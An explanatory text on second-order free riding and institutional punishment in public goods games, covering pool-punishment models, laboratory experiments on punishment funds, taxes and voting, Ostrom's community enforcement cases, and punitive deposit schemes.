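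The same mixture emerged, with about 23 percent of players supporting a fund that fined defectors and nearly everyone else contributing only when such a fund existed. Players cooperated in 73 percent of games. The strategies within the mixture kept changing, but only in how players would have responded to situations that did not arise. When players could not see the funds, the population went through cycles like those in the 2010 model. Funds that fined contributors made cooperation less common.

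García and Traulsen also tested a fund that needed two supporters. The share of supporters rose to 43 percent, and groups set up a fund in 72 percent of games, almost as often as before. This result is better than what Schoenmakers and colleagues found for funds with several payers, probably because García and Traulsen charge supporters only if enough of them come forward, so a lone supporter loses nothing.

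### A fund that can run out of money

In the 2010 model, each payer adds a fixed amount to every offender's fine, however many offenders there are. In a group of five, one payment of 0.5 imposes fines of 4 in total if the other four players defect. If only one player defects, it takes four payments, totalling 2, to impose the same amount. The fund therefore costs least per unit of fines when there are the most offenders, which is the opposite of what one would expect of a police force.

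Perc (2012), in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riding*, checked whether payments into a punishment fund covered the cost of its fines. Players on a square grid play a public goods game with their neighbors and cannot opt out. Those who support the fund pay 1 each, and it fines every defector in the population a fixed amount, regardless of how many people pay. Players who contribute to the public good but not to the fund are fined a fraction of that amount.

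Supporters replaced non-payers only if the fine for not paying exceeded the payment of 1 that non-payers saved. When non-payers were fined half as much as defectors, this threshold corresponded to a fine of 2 for defectors. In simulations with a multiplier of 4, supporters died out when the fine for defectors was 1.99, and non-payers died out when it was 2.01. The fund was solvent only where non-payers had disappeared, though up to half the population still defected in some of those cases. Perc concludes that second-order free riders endanger the fund more than defectors do.

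That conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The fund fines people the same way everywhere, so the difference in payoff between supporters and non-payers is constant and one group always eliminates the other. If any non-payers remain in the long run, no supporters are left to finance the fund. Perc acknowledges that assuming unconditional punishment rules out the stable coexistence seen in real life. The fund also keeps imposing fines when it is in deficit, which Perc suggests it could finance with loans. The model does show clearly how large the fine for not paying has to be.

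Salahshour (2020), in *The evolution of punishing institutions*, asked how a punishment fund with limited money should divide it between fining defectors and fining contributors who have not paid into the fund. Contributors can pay into such a fund, and defectors can pay into their own, which fines contributors. Groups have nine members, and nobody can stay out of the game. Payment for punishment disappeared if the funds spent too little or nearly everything on fining non-payers. Between those extremes, contributors who paid for punishment could take over if the public good was productive enough and the fund effective enough.

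Salahshour argues that punishment can therefore evolve without other mechanisms, such as optional participation. But the simulations that support this began with all four strategies equally common, so a quarter of the population was already contributing and paying to punish defectors. In a well-mixed population, a state where everyone defects and nobody pays for punishment was also stable whenever the multiplier was smaller than the group size. Like the fund in Sasaki and colleagues' model before they added rewards, this one can persist once payers are common but has trouble growing from a few. Placing the players on a grid usually made this harder, because the fund then had to be more effective.

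The published version of the model, *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations*, also lets the fund pay out rewards when there is nobody to fine. Punishment then evolves more easily, and money collected in a group without offenders is no longer wasted.

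## Do people set up and pay for punishment pools?

The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi ran the first experiment on a punishment fund and published it in 1986 as *The Provision of a Sanctioning System as a Public Good*. Forty-eight groups of four people played a mutual aid game in which the other three players received double whatever a player gave. Some groups could also pay into a fund used to fine whoever had given the least. The fine equaled the money in the fund in some of these groups and was twice as much in others.

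Players faced no fine for failing to pay into the fund, so each had a financial reason to leave the paying to others. Many paid anyway, and people gave more when the fund was powerful. Yamagishi had also measured how much participants trusted other people. Distrustful participants gave less than trusting ones when there was no fund, but paid more into the fund when there was one. Yamagishi argued that people who want everyone to cooperate, but do not expect it, will pay to make others cooperate.

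Yamagishi later repeated the experiment with 48 groups of North Americans and got the same main results. The Americans were more trusting than the Japanese and cooperated more without a fund. The two nationalities nevertheless paid similar amounts into the fund, contrary to Yamagishi's prediction.

Yamagishi's groups stayed together, so a player who paid into the fund could benefit later if the fine led the lowest contributor to give more. Later experimenters tested funds that also fine people who do not pay into them, as in the model by Sigmund and colleagues.

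### Fining the non-payers

Traulsen and colleagues put 100 people into groups of five. In each round, players could stay out and receive €0.40 or join a public goods game, in which each €0.50 contribution became €1.55 and was shared equally among the participants. Those who joined could pay a €0.50 tax to the "police", who then took €1 from each defector for every player who had paid. Under peer punishment, players saw the contributions first and could then pay €0.50 for each person they fined €1. In the main part of the experiment, contributors who did not pay for punishment went unfined for ten rounds, then faced the same fine as defectors for the next 15.

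Six groups could punish only through the police. Few players paid the tax during the first ten rounds. Once non-payers faced fines, most of the group paid in 83 percent of the last ten rounds, though with so few groups this share was not statistically distinguishable from half. Defection fell, but average earnings also fell by about a third, to roughly €0.51 a round.

Eight other groups could use both peer punishment and the police. They used the police slightly more even before non-payers faced fines. After the fines began, most players in a group paid the police in 87.5 percent of the last ten rounds, and three or more players never used peer punishment in the same round.

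Every group played without the new rule first, so experience might explain some of the change. But the last six groups, which had only peer punishment, went through the same sequence and did not change significantly, so the difference probably came from how the rule works with a fund.

The players who paid the tax were in the trap that the theory describes. If all five contribute and pay the tax, each earns €0.55. Each would earn €1.05 if they all stopped paying and kept contributing, but a player who stops alone saves €0.50 and loses €4.

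### Choosing a fund over 50 rounds

Zhang and colleagues divided 238 first-year students in Vienna into 18 groups of 12 to 14, and each group played 50 rounds. Before each round, every student chose between a mutual aid game without punishment, one with peer punishment, one with pool punishment, and staying out. Students then played only with the members of their group who had made the same choice. The payoffs were the same as in the earlier five-player example, and staying out earned 0.5.

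After each round, students learned how many people had chosen each game and strategy and how much each strategy had earned, but not who had done what. They then had 15 seconds to choose again. In nine groups the fund fined only defectors, and in the other nine it also fined contributors who had not paid into it.

| | Fund fines only defectors | Fund also fines non-payers |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that settled on pool punishment | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
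| Groups that settled on peer punishment | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Students choosing pool punishment, round 1 | 31% | 36% |
| Students choosing pool punishment, round 50 | 19% | 63% |
| Students choosing peer punishment, round 1 | 56% | 55% |
| Students choosing peer punishment, round 50 | 48% | 33% |
| Decisions to contribute to mutual aid | 49% | 88% |
| Pool players who paid into the fund | 5% | 99% |

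A group counts as settled if most of its members chose the same game in each of the last ten rounds. Six of the groups whose fund fined only defectors never settled.

The students began with nearly the same preferences under both rules, and the difference emerged within about 20 rounds. Most of them appear to have learned by comparing earnings. Of the 2,850 switches between strategies, 71 percent were to one that was earning more at the time. Zhang and colleagues classified 79 percent of the students as social learners, meaning that at least 90 percent of their decisions were to move to a better-paid strategy or stay with the best-paid one.

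Nearly everyone in the last row paid, partly because of who chose to join. Students who disliked the tax could choose peer punishment or stay out, and those who joined the pool game knew what would happen if they did not pay. The experiment therefore shows that many people will accept a compulsory payment when they can see that it works, although almost nobody paid when the payment was voluntary.

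Peer punishment did better than the 2010 model had predicted for groups whose fund fined non-payers. In those groups, only 9 percent of decisions in the peer punishment game were to punish, but this was enough to keep defection there to 16 percent. Punishers averaged 3.78 units per round, including the 3 units that everyone received, while contributors who did not punish averaged 4.77.

Students in this experiment ended up with about as much on average in the pool game (4.46) as under peer punishment (4.49). If everyone in a pool game contributed and paid into the fund, each ended the round with 4.5, compared with 5 in a peer punishment game where nobody defected. But defections and fines lowered the average under peer punishment, and the fund cost about as much to run as the losses it prevented.

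Neither experiment let punished players retaliate or anyone corrupt the fund. Zhang and colleagues deliberately tested idealised versions of both kinds of punishment.

### A vote on the tax

In *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment* (2014), Christian Hilbe, Traulsen and two others asked how people who rarely fine non-punishers themselves might come to support an authority that does. They had 125 biology students in Kiel play in groups of five, with the same safe payoff, contribution and multiplier as in Traulsen's experiment. One taxpayer was enough to set up the fund, which fined each offence €1. Players learned whether a fund existed before they decided whether to contribute.

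Students first played both with and without fines for non-payers, in two blocks of ten rounds. In the second block, 61.4 percent of players contributed when non-payers were not fined, and 96.5 percent when they were. Average earnings rose from €0.63 to €0.86 a round.

The students then played 15 more rounds in which they could choose the rule. In 15 groups, they voted once by secret ballot, and the majority's choice applied to everyone until the end. Twelve of these groups voted to fine non-payers. In the other ten groups, each student chose a rule before every round and played only with those who had made the same choice. At first, eight of these groups had a majority against fines, although all ten had earned more with them. Over the 15 rounds, students who chose individually earned €0.64 on average, compared with €0.86 for those who had voted.

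Hilbe and colleagues suggest two reasons. A vote that binds everyone for 15 rounds encourages people to think about the long run, and a student who votes for the tax knows the others will have to pay it too. In questionnaires, students who could move freely said they had hoped everyone would play fair and make a punishment fund unnecessary. None of these students' groups cooperated in all 15 rounds without paying taxes, and only one of the voting groups did.

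The experiment's design was another reason. A student who was the only one to choose a rule had nobody to play with and received only the safe payoff of €0.40. If two students chose it, they had to split the cost of the fund. So moving first was risky, whereas a vote moved the whole group at once.

Students who could move freely also changed their minds. The share who chose to fine non-payers rose from 20 percent in the first five rounds to 55 percent in the last five, and four more groups gained a majority for it. This resembles the shift in Vienna, where most students started with peer punishment and the fund overtook it within the first 20 rounds. Moving freely may therefore lead to the same outcome as voting, but more slowly and with losses along the way.

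The students in Kiel could vote on the kind of fund but not on whether to have one. Guillen, Schwieren and Staffiero (2007), in *Why feed the Leviathan?*, gave groups that choice. After seven rounds of a public goods game with a central system of fines, some groups voted on whether to keep it, and all of them abolished it. Over the next seven rounds, they still contributed far more than groups that had never had the system. People who have learned to cooperate under a fund may keep cooperating for a while without it, but seven rounds are too few to tell whether defection would have returned, as it does in the models once punishers are rare.

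### Why the tax raised earnings in one experiment and lowered them in the other

Fining non-payers raised earnings in Kiel by more than a third and cut them by about a third in Traulsen's experiment, though the two games were otherwise much alike. The main reason is how the experimenters set the tax. Traulsen and colleagues charged every taxpayer €0.50, no matter how many there were. Hilbe and colleagues assumed that a police force has a large fixed cost, which the taxpayers share. With *i* taxpayers and fines for non-payers, each paid

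0.05 + 0.50/*i* euros.

| | Flat tax | Shared tax |
|---|---|---|
| Tax if one player pays | €0.50 | €0.55 |
| Tax per player if all five pay | €0.50 | €0.15 |
| Total tax if all five pay | €2.50 | €0.75 |
| Earnings per player if all five contribute and pay | €0.55 | €0.90 |

These differences are large enough to reverse both results. If the students in Kiel had faced the flat tax, even perfect cooperation would have earned them €0.55, less than the €0.63 they earned without fines for non-payers. If Traulsen's players had shared the tax, perfect cooperation would have earned them €0.90, more than the highest average of €0.79 in that experiment.

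Traulsen and colleagues deliberately set a high tax to see whether people would choose a stable arrangement over a more profitable one. The tax also paid for more punishment than the groups needed. In a group of five, a player who contributes €0.50 gets €0.31 back, so defecting saves only €0.19. A €1 fine, funded by one taxpayer, would have deterred that, but a defector among four taxpayers faced a fine of €4.

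Sharing the tax does not remove the temptation to avoid it. Without fines for non-payers, the students in Kiel each faced what game theorists call a volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone needs somebody to pay and hopes it will be somebody else. A self-interested player is indifferent between paying and not paying when the expected tax equals the expected loss from a round in which nobody pays:

expected tax = 1.05 × (1 − *q*)⁴,

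where *q* is the probability that each of the other four pays. A player who pays in a round where nobody else does secures €1.05 for themselves, because the whole group then contributes. In this version the fixed cost was €0.45, and the solution is a *q* of about 26 percent. Each side of the equation is then worth about €0.32. With five players, somebody pays in 77 percent of rounds, which brings average earnings to €0.73. The students did somewhat worse than this, while those who faced fines for not paying came close to the predicted €0.90.

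Hilbe and colleagues also checked whether their result depended on fines for non-payers costing almost nothing to add. If fining both defectors and non-payers cost twice as much as fining only defectors, full cooperation would still earn €0.82.

### Whom should the fund fine first?

The funds in these experiments could fine every offender at once. A real fund may run out of money, so it matters whom it fines first. Ozono and colleagues predicted that a fund would do better by fining people who had not paid into it before fining defectors, even though its purpose is to get people to contribute to the public good.

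Ozono and colleagues compared four rules for a punishment fund over 15 rounds of the 20-token public goods game described earlier, played in groups of four. In every round, each player also received 9 tokens, which they could keep or pay into the fund. The fund took everything from the worst offender, then from the next worst, until its money ran out. Depending on the rule, it fined only defectors, only non-payers, defectors and then non-payers, or non-payers and then defectors.

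In the first experiment, each token in the fund removed one token from an offender. Players paid more into the fund when it fined only non-payers or fined them first. Contributions to the public good were high only when the fund fined non-payers first, then defectors. When it fined only non-payers, the fund was well funded, but players had no reason to contribute to the public good.

The order of punishment mattered because the fund was small. Even if all four players pay in full, it holds only 36 tokens, while a player who contributes nothing when the others contribute everything has 44. If defectors are punished first, the whole fund can therefore be spent on one of them, so people who haven't paid into it face little risk of punishment.

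In the second experiment, each token in the fund removed three tokens from offenders. A full fund could now take 108 tokens, which left 64 after fining that defector. Players now contributed and paid at high levels whichever kind of offender the fund fined first, but clearly less when it fined only defectors.

Fining non-payers first did not make the groups richer in either experiment. In the first experiment, people kept paying into the fund even after everyone was contributing, and the money went unused. Ozono and colleagues point out that a ruler who could keep the surplus would have reason to prefer this rule.

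### Fining only the worst offender

Another way to save money is to fine as few people as possible. In *Gun for hire*, Andreoni and Gee (2012) proposed an enforcer who fines only the lowest contributor, just enough that this person would rather have been the second lowest. They compare the enforcer to a building superintendent or team captain whom a small organisation puts in charge of keeping order.

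The lowest contributors each pay a fine equal to the gap between the lowest and second-lowest contributions, plus one unit. If everyone contributes the same amount but less than the maximum, each pays a fine of one unit. Suppose four players can each contribute up to five units, and each unit contributed returns 0.4 to everyone. If all four contribute four units, each pays a fine of 1. A player who raises their contribution to five gives up 0.6 but avoids the fine. The other three are now the lowest contributors, and each pays a fine of 2 until they also contribute five. Once everyone contributes five, there are no fines, and a player who drops back to four would keep an extra 0.6 but pay a fine of 2.

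The same reasoning applies if nobody contributes, since the first player to contribute one unit loses 0.6 but avoids a fine of 1. Everyone defecting is therefore not an equilibrium once the enforcer is in place, although it is in the punishment fund models that Sigmund and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues analysed.

According to the working-paper version of *Gun For Hire*, groups were willing to pay for an enforcer more than 70 percent of the time, and having one raised their welfare by 15 to 40 percent. Most of the gain came from players no longer punishing one another. A group got its enforcer once its members' payments reached a set total. This rule made it easier to pay, because a player whose payment completes the total can gain from making it. Paying is therefore partly a matter of coordination.

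Liu, Riyanto and Zhang (2019), in *Firing the right bullets*, tested how much the size of the fines matters. They let players choose among 21 levels of contribution instead of six and varied both the extra unit charged to the lowest contributor and the fine for a tie. In theory, the enforcer should still bring about full contributions without the extra unit if the fine for a tie is large enough. In the experiment, contributions declined without the extra unit, whatever the fine for a tie. People apparently need a clear penalty for coming last, even when a smaller one would make coming last unprofitable.

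### A leader who keeps what is left

The funds in these experiments follow fixed rules and nobody profits from them, but in villages and kingdoms the person who punishes has often also collected the money. Ozono, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game*, gave this role to one player in a group of six. The other five, the followers, each decided whether to put 100 tokens into a common pool, which the experimenters doubled and split among the followers. Each follower then decided whether to give the leader 20 tokens. The leader could use these tokens to fine any follower twice the amount spent, and kept the rest. The groups repeated this 15 times.

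A follower who holds back 100 tokens loses 40 from their own share of the pool, so defecting gains them 60. The leader can fine only in steps of 40, so deterring one defector requires a fine of 80, which uses up the support of two followers. A leader supported by all five can fine two defectors this much at once.

In 18 other groups, the experimenters funded the leader, and followers could not give or withhold support. Leaders who depended on their followers fined defectors more heavily. Eight of the 27 groups with such a leader averaged contributions above 80 percent, compared with none of the 18. But average contributions did not differ significantly between the two kinds of group, because groups with a dependent leader tended to do either very well or very badly.

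Ozono and colleagues traced this to how the leaders used their power. Ten leaders fined both defectors and followers who did not support them, seven fined only defectors, and five fined only followers who withheld support. Three fitted none of these patterns, and the analysis excluded two who had fined followers who both contributed and gave support. Groups whose leader fined both kinds of offender contributed more and gave the leader more support, and their followers earned more. Leaders who fined only defectors received little support, as do punishment funds that do not fine non-payers.

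A leader has little financial reason to choose the pattern of fines that is best for the group. Leaders who fined only people who withheld support earned about as much as those who also fined people who did not contribute to the public good, and they out-earned their followers by an average of 43 tokens a round instead of 5. The system gives leaders a reason to punish second-order free riders, but leaves it to them whether to protect the public good as well.

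The leaders chose their own way of punishing, so we can't tell from these comparisons how much of the difference was caused by the punishment method. A leader with generous followers could fine more kinds of offence, which would produce some of the same pattern.

### Choosing between formal and informal sanctions

Economists often call fines from a central scheme formal sanctions and peer punishment informal sanctions. Some experiments let groups vote on which to use. Thomas Markussen, Louis Putterman and Jean-Robert Tyran had groups of five play for 24 rounds and vote at set points between two arrangements. Kenju Kamei, Putterman and Tyran also let groups decide what the formal fines should be.

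As Liu and colleagues summarise the results, people preferred informal sanctions when formal ones were costly to set up, but formal schemes were popular and worked well when there was no such cost. Groups that chose informal sanctions also did well, in both contributions and earnings. As in the comparison between the flat and the shared tax, people's willingness to have a central scheme depends on what it costs to run when nobody is breaking the rules.

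Voting was free in these experiments, and the result bound everyone. The groups therefore chose between two ways of punishing, but no member could benefit from the formal scheme while leaving others to set it up.

### Paying attention to the government

Kamei, Putterman and Tyran (2019) argue in *Civic engagement as a second-order public good* that second-order free riding takes another form when a state can force people to pay taxes and can fine tax evaders. The state may misuse its power unless enough citizens follow the news, vote and remove corrupt officials. This takes time, and one citizen's effort has almost no effect on the outcome.

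Their experiment had 480 participants in sessions of 24. In each of the 15 main rounds, players first had 40 seconds to solve puzzles about either consumers or politicians. A consumer puzzle earned the player 10 points in half the sessions and 22 in the rest. A political puzzle earned the player nothing but raised the group's chance of having a system of fines that round. The group had no fines if it solved 10 or fewer political puzzles. Each further puzzle added one thirtieth to the chance, so 40 puzzles made fines certain.

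The players then divided 20 tokens between their own business and the public sector. The group did best if each player put 8 tokens into the public sector. Under the system of fines, a player lost 18 points for every token short of 8, which was enough to make contributing 8 the best choice. Players could then expect to earn 258 points each, compared with 100 if nobody contributed.

A political puzzle could therefore raise a player's own expected earnings by at most 158/30, or about 5 points, compared with 10 or 22 points for a consumer puzzle. The same political puzzle was worth up to 126 points to all 24 players combined. If everyone solved two political puzzles instead of two consumer puzzles at the lower rate, each would give up 20 points and gain 158.

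When the cost was low, players kept solving enough political puzzles, and their effort did not fade over the rounds as contributions to public goods usually do. Kamei and colleagues call this the leverage effect, because a small sacrifice by many people secures a system that draws a much larger contribution from everyone. Engagement also rose when players could see what others in their circle of six were doing and express approval or disapproval.

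Nobody faced a fine for ignoring the political puzzles, so players supported punishment voluntarily, as in Yamagishi's experiment. This worked in groups of 24, where a player could not expect to make much difference. But the instructions described the puzzles as civic engagement and compared them to signing petitions and voting. People who think of voting as a duty may have been more willing to solve the puzzles than to pay into an unnamed fund. The students in Vienna, whose instructions used the word "punishment", almost never paid for it voluntarily.

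### Communities that pay their own monitors

Outside the laboratory, many communities have set up and paid for their own enforcement without relying on a state. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom described several such systems that had lasted for centuries.

In the Swiss village of Törbel, farmers could send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. The local official who fined violators kept half of each fine. In some Japanese villages, detectives on horseback patrolled the common land in pairs, looking for people who took wood or fodder out of season. They could demand cash and sake from anyone they caught and keep it for their own entertainment. Some villages hired detectives, while others required eligible men to take turns doing the job.

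These arrangements reduce the burden of enforcement on the rest of the community in different ways. When a monitor is paid partly from fines, offenders cover much of the expense, but that income stops if everyone obeys. A fund paid for in advance is most valuable then, because its inspectors keep working. Taking turns as monitor is closer to pool punishment, because every household owes its share of the work whether or not there is anyone to catch, and the others notice who fails to turn up.

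The *zanjeras*, farmer-run irrigation associations in the Philippines, compensate their officials with land. The officials farm plots at the far end of the canals, where water arrives last, so they lose their crops if they let people upstream take too much. Unlike the leaders in Ozono and colleagues' study, they therefore have a personal reason to protect the common good.

Ostrom also stressed that much monitoring takes little effort. When farmers take turns using irrigation water, the next in line is waiting at the canal and wants the previous one to finish on time. Such communities need to pay for less enforcement than the models assume. However, Ostrom chose her cases because they had lasted or failed, so they show which arrangements can work but not how often communities manage to establish one.

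Gibson, Williams and Ostrom studied 178 groups of forest users in *Local Enforcement and Better Forests* (2005) and found that forests were in better condition where groups regularly monitored and enforced their rules. This held whether or not the groups were formally organised, and whether or not they depended heavily on the forest. People may also be more willing to guard healthy forests, so this comparison can't show whether the enforcement or the good condition came first.

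In *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (2010), Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld studied 49 groups in Ethiopia whose members patrol their forests themselves. They used a cooperative game to identify conditional cooperators, people who contribute if others do. Groups with more conditional cooperators had healthier forests, and their members spent more time on patrol. The study links people's choices in an experiment to their unpaid enforcement in daily life, which the studies of students could not do.

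In *Centralized Sanctioning and Legitimate Authority Promote Cooperation in Humans* (2011), Baldassarri and Grossman had 1,543 Ugandan farmers play a public goods game, with one person in each group able to fine the others. Farmers contributed more when they had elected that person than when the person was chosen by lottery. The experimenters supplied the money for the fines, so the farmers did not have to decide whether to pay for an enforcer.

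## How would punitive deposits work, and have deposits been tried?

A deposit is meant to be as visible as a punishment fund and as cheap as peer punishment is when nobody breaks the rules. Players hand over money before the game, so everyone can see who has paid, and they get it back afterwards if they keep their promise to contribute, to punish, or to do both.

### A deposit for contributing

*Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2009) proposed the simpler version, in which players promise only to contribute. Each player can first pay a deposit to a neutral holder. If everyone pays, the group plays a public goods game, and the holder returns the deposits of players who contribute the agreed amount and keeps the others. If anyone refuses, the holder returns all the deposits and the group plays the ordinary game, in which self-interested players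 contribute nothing.

The deposit has to be larger than the gain from free riding. In the four-player game with 20 tokens each, a contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to the player who contributed it, so a player gains 0.6 for each token kept. Keeping all 20 gains 12 tokens, whatever the others do, and a deposit of 13 turns that gain into a loss. If the other three contribute everything, a player who does the same ends up with 32 tokens, and one who contributes nothing ends up with 44 − 13 = 31. A player who contributes 19 tokens also loses the whole deposit and gains only 0.6 from the token kept.

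In general, the deposit must be larger than

(*a* − *b*)*c*,

where *c* is the agreed contribution, *a* is the cost of contributing one unit and *b* is what the contributor gets back from it. *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions* (2007), the working-paper version, contains the proof. The three values can differ between players, so a country with high costs would have to pay a larger deposit for the same contribution.

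Gerber and Wichardt had international agreements in mind, such as the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, because no world government can fine a country that breaks an agreement. Collecting a fine from an unwilling offender takes power, but the holder of a deposit can keep it simply by refusing to return it. Nobody in the group has to pay a fee for punishment, so there is no fee for second-order free riders to avoid. The holder also does not need to investigate much, because the rules can require players to prove that they contributed before they get their money back.

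People might free ride on the deposits by letting others make binding promises while they stay free to defect. The rule that one refusal cancels the agreement prevents this. In the example, a player who refuses ends up with 20 tokens instead of 32, because nobody contributes. Paying the deposit is also safe, since the holder returns it if somebody else refuses.

However, a player's payment changes nothing if someone else is going to refuse anyway, so nobody paying can also be an equilibrium. If the holder keeps 5 percent of each deposit to cover its costs, a player who pays loses 0.65 tokens if someone else refuses and gains 11.35 if everyone else pays. A player should therefore pay if there is more than about a 5 percent chance that all three others will. This is a mild problem in a group of four, but in a group of 100 where each member has a 1 percent chance of refusing, for whatever reason,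 the agreement fails 63 percent of the time.

Players also need enough money for both the contribution and the deposit. Somebody with only 20 tokens can pledge at most about 12.5, because the deposit takes the other 7.5. Gerber and Wichardt suggest carrying out large projects in steps so that players can reuse their deposits. In the example, the 7.5 tokens returned after the first step would cover a second pledge of about 4.7 and its deposit, and further steps would bring the total contribution close to 20.

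Free riding returns if the agreement doesn't require everybody to join. Suppose it takes effect when three of the four players have paid. The three contribute 60 tokens in total and end up with 24 each, while the fourth keeps 20 tokens, shares in the public good and ends up with 44. Each player would rather be the one who stays out, but if two stay out, the agreement fails. To go ahead without unanimity, members need a way to punish people who stay out, and somebody has to pay for that punishment.

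### A deposit for punishing

*Commitment to Cooperation and Peer Punishment* (Sasaki, Okada and colleagues, 2015) models a very large population in which the promise to cooperate includes a promise to punish. The model has three stages.

1. **Commitment.** Each player can make a deposit of *d*, pay into a punishment fund or do neither.
2. **Donation.** Players meet in random pairs, and each decides whether to give up *c* so that the other receives *b*. This is a mutual aid game for two.
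3. **Punishment.** Each player meets another random player, knows what that person did in the first two stages and can impose fines.

Players can be fined for failing to commit and for defecting. A non-committer is a player who has neither made a deposit nor paid into the fund. The fine for failing to commit is *f*₀ and the punisher's fee is *g*₀, while the fine for defecting is *f*₁ and the fee is *g*₁. A player who does both can receive both fines.

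| Strategy | Before the game | In the donation stage | Whom they fine | Who fines them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | Pays nothing | Defects | Nobody | Peer punishers, pool punishers, committers |
| Non-punishing contributor | Pays nothing | Donates | Nobody | Pool punishers, committers |
| Peer punisher | Pays nothing | Donates | Defectors | Pool punishers, committers |
| Pool punisher | Pays into the fund | Donates | Defectors and non-committers, through the fund | Nobody |
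| Committer | Makes a deposit | Donates | Defectors and non-committers, in person | Nobody |
| Fake committer | Makes a deposit | Defects | Nobody | Peer punishers, pool punishers, committers |

Committers get their deposits back, and fake committers lose theirs. Let *B* be the average benefit a player receives from others' donations. Let *z* be the share of the population that has not committed and *y* the share that defects, including fake committers. Let *p* be the share that fines non-committers and *q* the share that fines defectors. The average payoffs are as follows.

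| Strategy | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Defector | *B* − *f*₀*p* − *f*₁*q* |
| Non-punishing contributor | *B* − *c* − *f*₀*p* |
| Peer punisher | *B* − *c* − *f*₀*p* − *g*₁*y* |
| Pool punisher | *B* − *c* − *g*₀ − *g*₁ |
| Committer | *B* − *c* − *g*₀*z* − *g*₁*y* |
| Fake committer | *B* − *f*₁*q* − *d* |

Pool punishers always pay both fees. Committers pay them only when they meet somebody who deserves a fine, so they earn more than pool punishers whenever the two share a population. Sasaki and colleagues illustrate the model with a benefit of 3, a cost of 1, fees of 1 and fines of 3. Everybody earns 2 in a population of committers and 0 in a population of pool punishers, where the two fees equal the net gain from cooperation. These numbers are unfavorable to pool punishment, but a less expensive fund would only narrow the gap. Even if the fund returned 90 percent of the money it did not need,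 each pool punisher would still pay 0.2 when nobody offended, while a committer would pay nothing.

### What committers need in order to spread

The next table shows how common each kind of punisher must be to displace defectors or non-punishing contributors, when the population contains only that kind of punisher and the type it would displace.

| | Against defectors | Against non-punishing contributors |
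|---|---|---|
| Peer punishers | More than 50% | Never, since the two earn the same |
| Pool punishers | More than 50% | More than 67% |
| Committers | More than 37.5% | More than 25% |

Committers do better against defectors because they fine a defector twice, once for defecting and once for not committing. The deposit plays no part in this. Peer punishers who imposed a single fine of 6 for a fee of 2 would face the same threshold of 37.5 percent.

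Punitive deposits differ from peer punishment in the last column. Non-punishing contributors can drift into a population of peer punishers, but among committers they can be identified because they have made no deposit. Any fine for this, however small, makes them worse off than committers, who have almost nobody to punish and so pay almost nothing. Pool punishers can keep non-punishing contributors out only with a fine larger than the payment to the fund, which is 2 in the example.

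Sasaki and colleagues then had committers, pool punishers, defectors, and non-punishing contributors compete. About 65 percent of all possible starting mixtures led to a population of only committers, and the rest led to one of only defectors. Pool punishment never prevailed, because a single committer in a population of pool punishers earns 2 while the pool punishers earn 0.

The 65 percent figure weights every starting mixture equally, including many that already have plenty of punishers. A lone committer among defectors loses 3, the combined cost of donating and both fees, while the defectors lose almost nothing. Deposits are therefore no better than a fund at getting cooperation started. Sasaki and colleagues think deposits are most likely to take over where a fund is already working. The fund would first have to overcome defection by some other means, such as optional participation or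 rewards, and people could then replace it with deposits, which cost less.

### Keeping out the defector who makes a deposit

A fake committer makes a deposit to avoid the fine for not committing, and then defects. When almost everyone else is a committer, a committer earns *B* − *c* and a fake committer earns *B* − *f*₁ − *d*. Faking does not pay if

*f*₁ + *d* > *c*,

that is, if the fine and the lost deposit together exceed the cost of cooperating. Where there are pool punishers, a faker earning more than they do could also spread, and pool punishers have the fund payment to make up for. Sasaki and colleagues therefore give a stricter condition that is enough for any mixture of committers and pool punishers:

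*d* > *g*₀ + *g*₁ + *c*.

In their example, the deposit has to be above 3.

In the example, the fine of 3 would deter a faker among committers even without a deposit, because defecting saves only 1. But committers must be willing to pay the fee for imposing that fine, and the deposit's more important function is to make them willing. A committer who meets a defector who has made no deposit must pay 2 to impose both fines. Not punishing saves the 2 but forfeits the committer's own deposit, so punishing is the better choice whenever the deposit is larger than 2.

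In the model, deposits also stop the regress because the holder keeps the deposit of any player who fails to punish, so nobody has to pay a fee for a second fine. Yamagishi and Takahashi had avoided the regress by assuming that the same people who cooperate also punish. Deposits link the two because a player must do both to recover the money.

Sasaki and colleagues add that a promise to cooperate would be enough if everyone had to make a deposit. Committers have to punish only because people can refuse. Gerber and Wichardt's veto avoids this problem by leaving nobody outside the agreement.

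### The committer who would never punish

Another kind of faker is much harder to keep out. This player makes a deposit and cooperates but does not intend to punish anybody. As long as everyone else has committed and cooperates, there is nobody to punish, so the faker never breaks the promise, gets the deposit back and earns exactly as much as an honest committer. Sasaki and colleagues concede that selection therefore favors neither, and that neutral drift can fill the population with committers who would not punish.

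In the example, defecting without a deposit saves 1 and leads to an average fine of 6 times the share of honest committers. Defection therefore gives the higher payoff when fewer than one in six players would punish. In a population of 99 honest committers and one who would not punish, there is a one in 84 chance that the honest ones fall to 16 before everyone is honest again. The corresponding chance for peer punishers in the five-player game was one in 75, so by this measure a deposit is hardly safer than ordinary peer punishment.

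When somebody does offend, though, a deposit system exposes the people who do not punish, and they lose their deposits. Under peer punishment, an outbreak of defection weakens the punishers instead. Suppose that one committer in 100 defects by mistake in each round and that the deposit is 4. A committer who never punishes saves a fee of 1 in one round out of 100 but loses 4 in the same round, an average loss of 0.03 a round. This gives honest committers a small but steady advantage, which grows with the size of the deposit. So occasional offenders protect the system if they appear before honest committers have become rare. If they appear too late, defectors may spread faster than the dishonest committers disappear.

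Mistakes have a similar effect in *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (Han, 2021), which models pairs of players who can agree beforehand to cooperate. Some players cooperate only under an agreement, and others cooperate with or without one. If everybody always agrees, both types earn the same, and none of the model's strategies is fully stable. If players occasionally fail to join an agreement by mistake, those who cooperate regardless lose out in the pairs without one. Joining, and cooperating only when the other player has joined too, can then be stable.

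Sasaki and colleagues propose making committers prove that they are willing to punish. A person could fake this willingness, but the researchers argue that doing so would take continuous effort if an inspection might come at any moment. Their model does not include such inspections, and they acknowledge that it needs further development on the psychological side.

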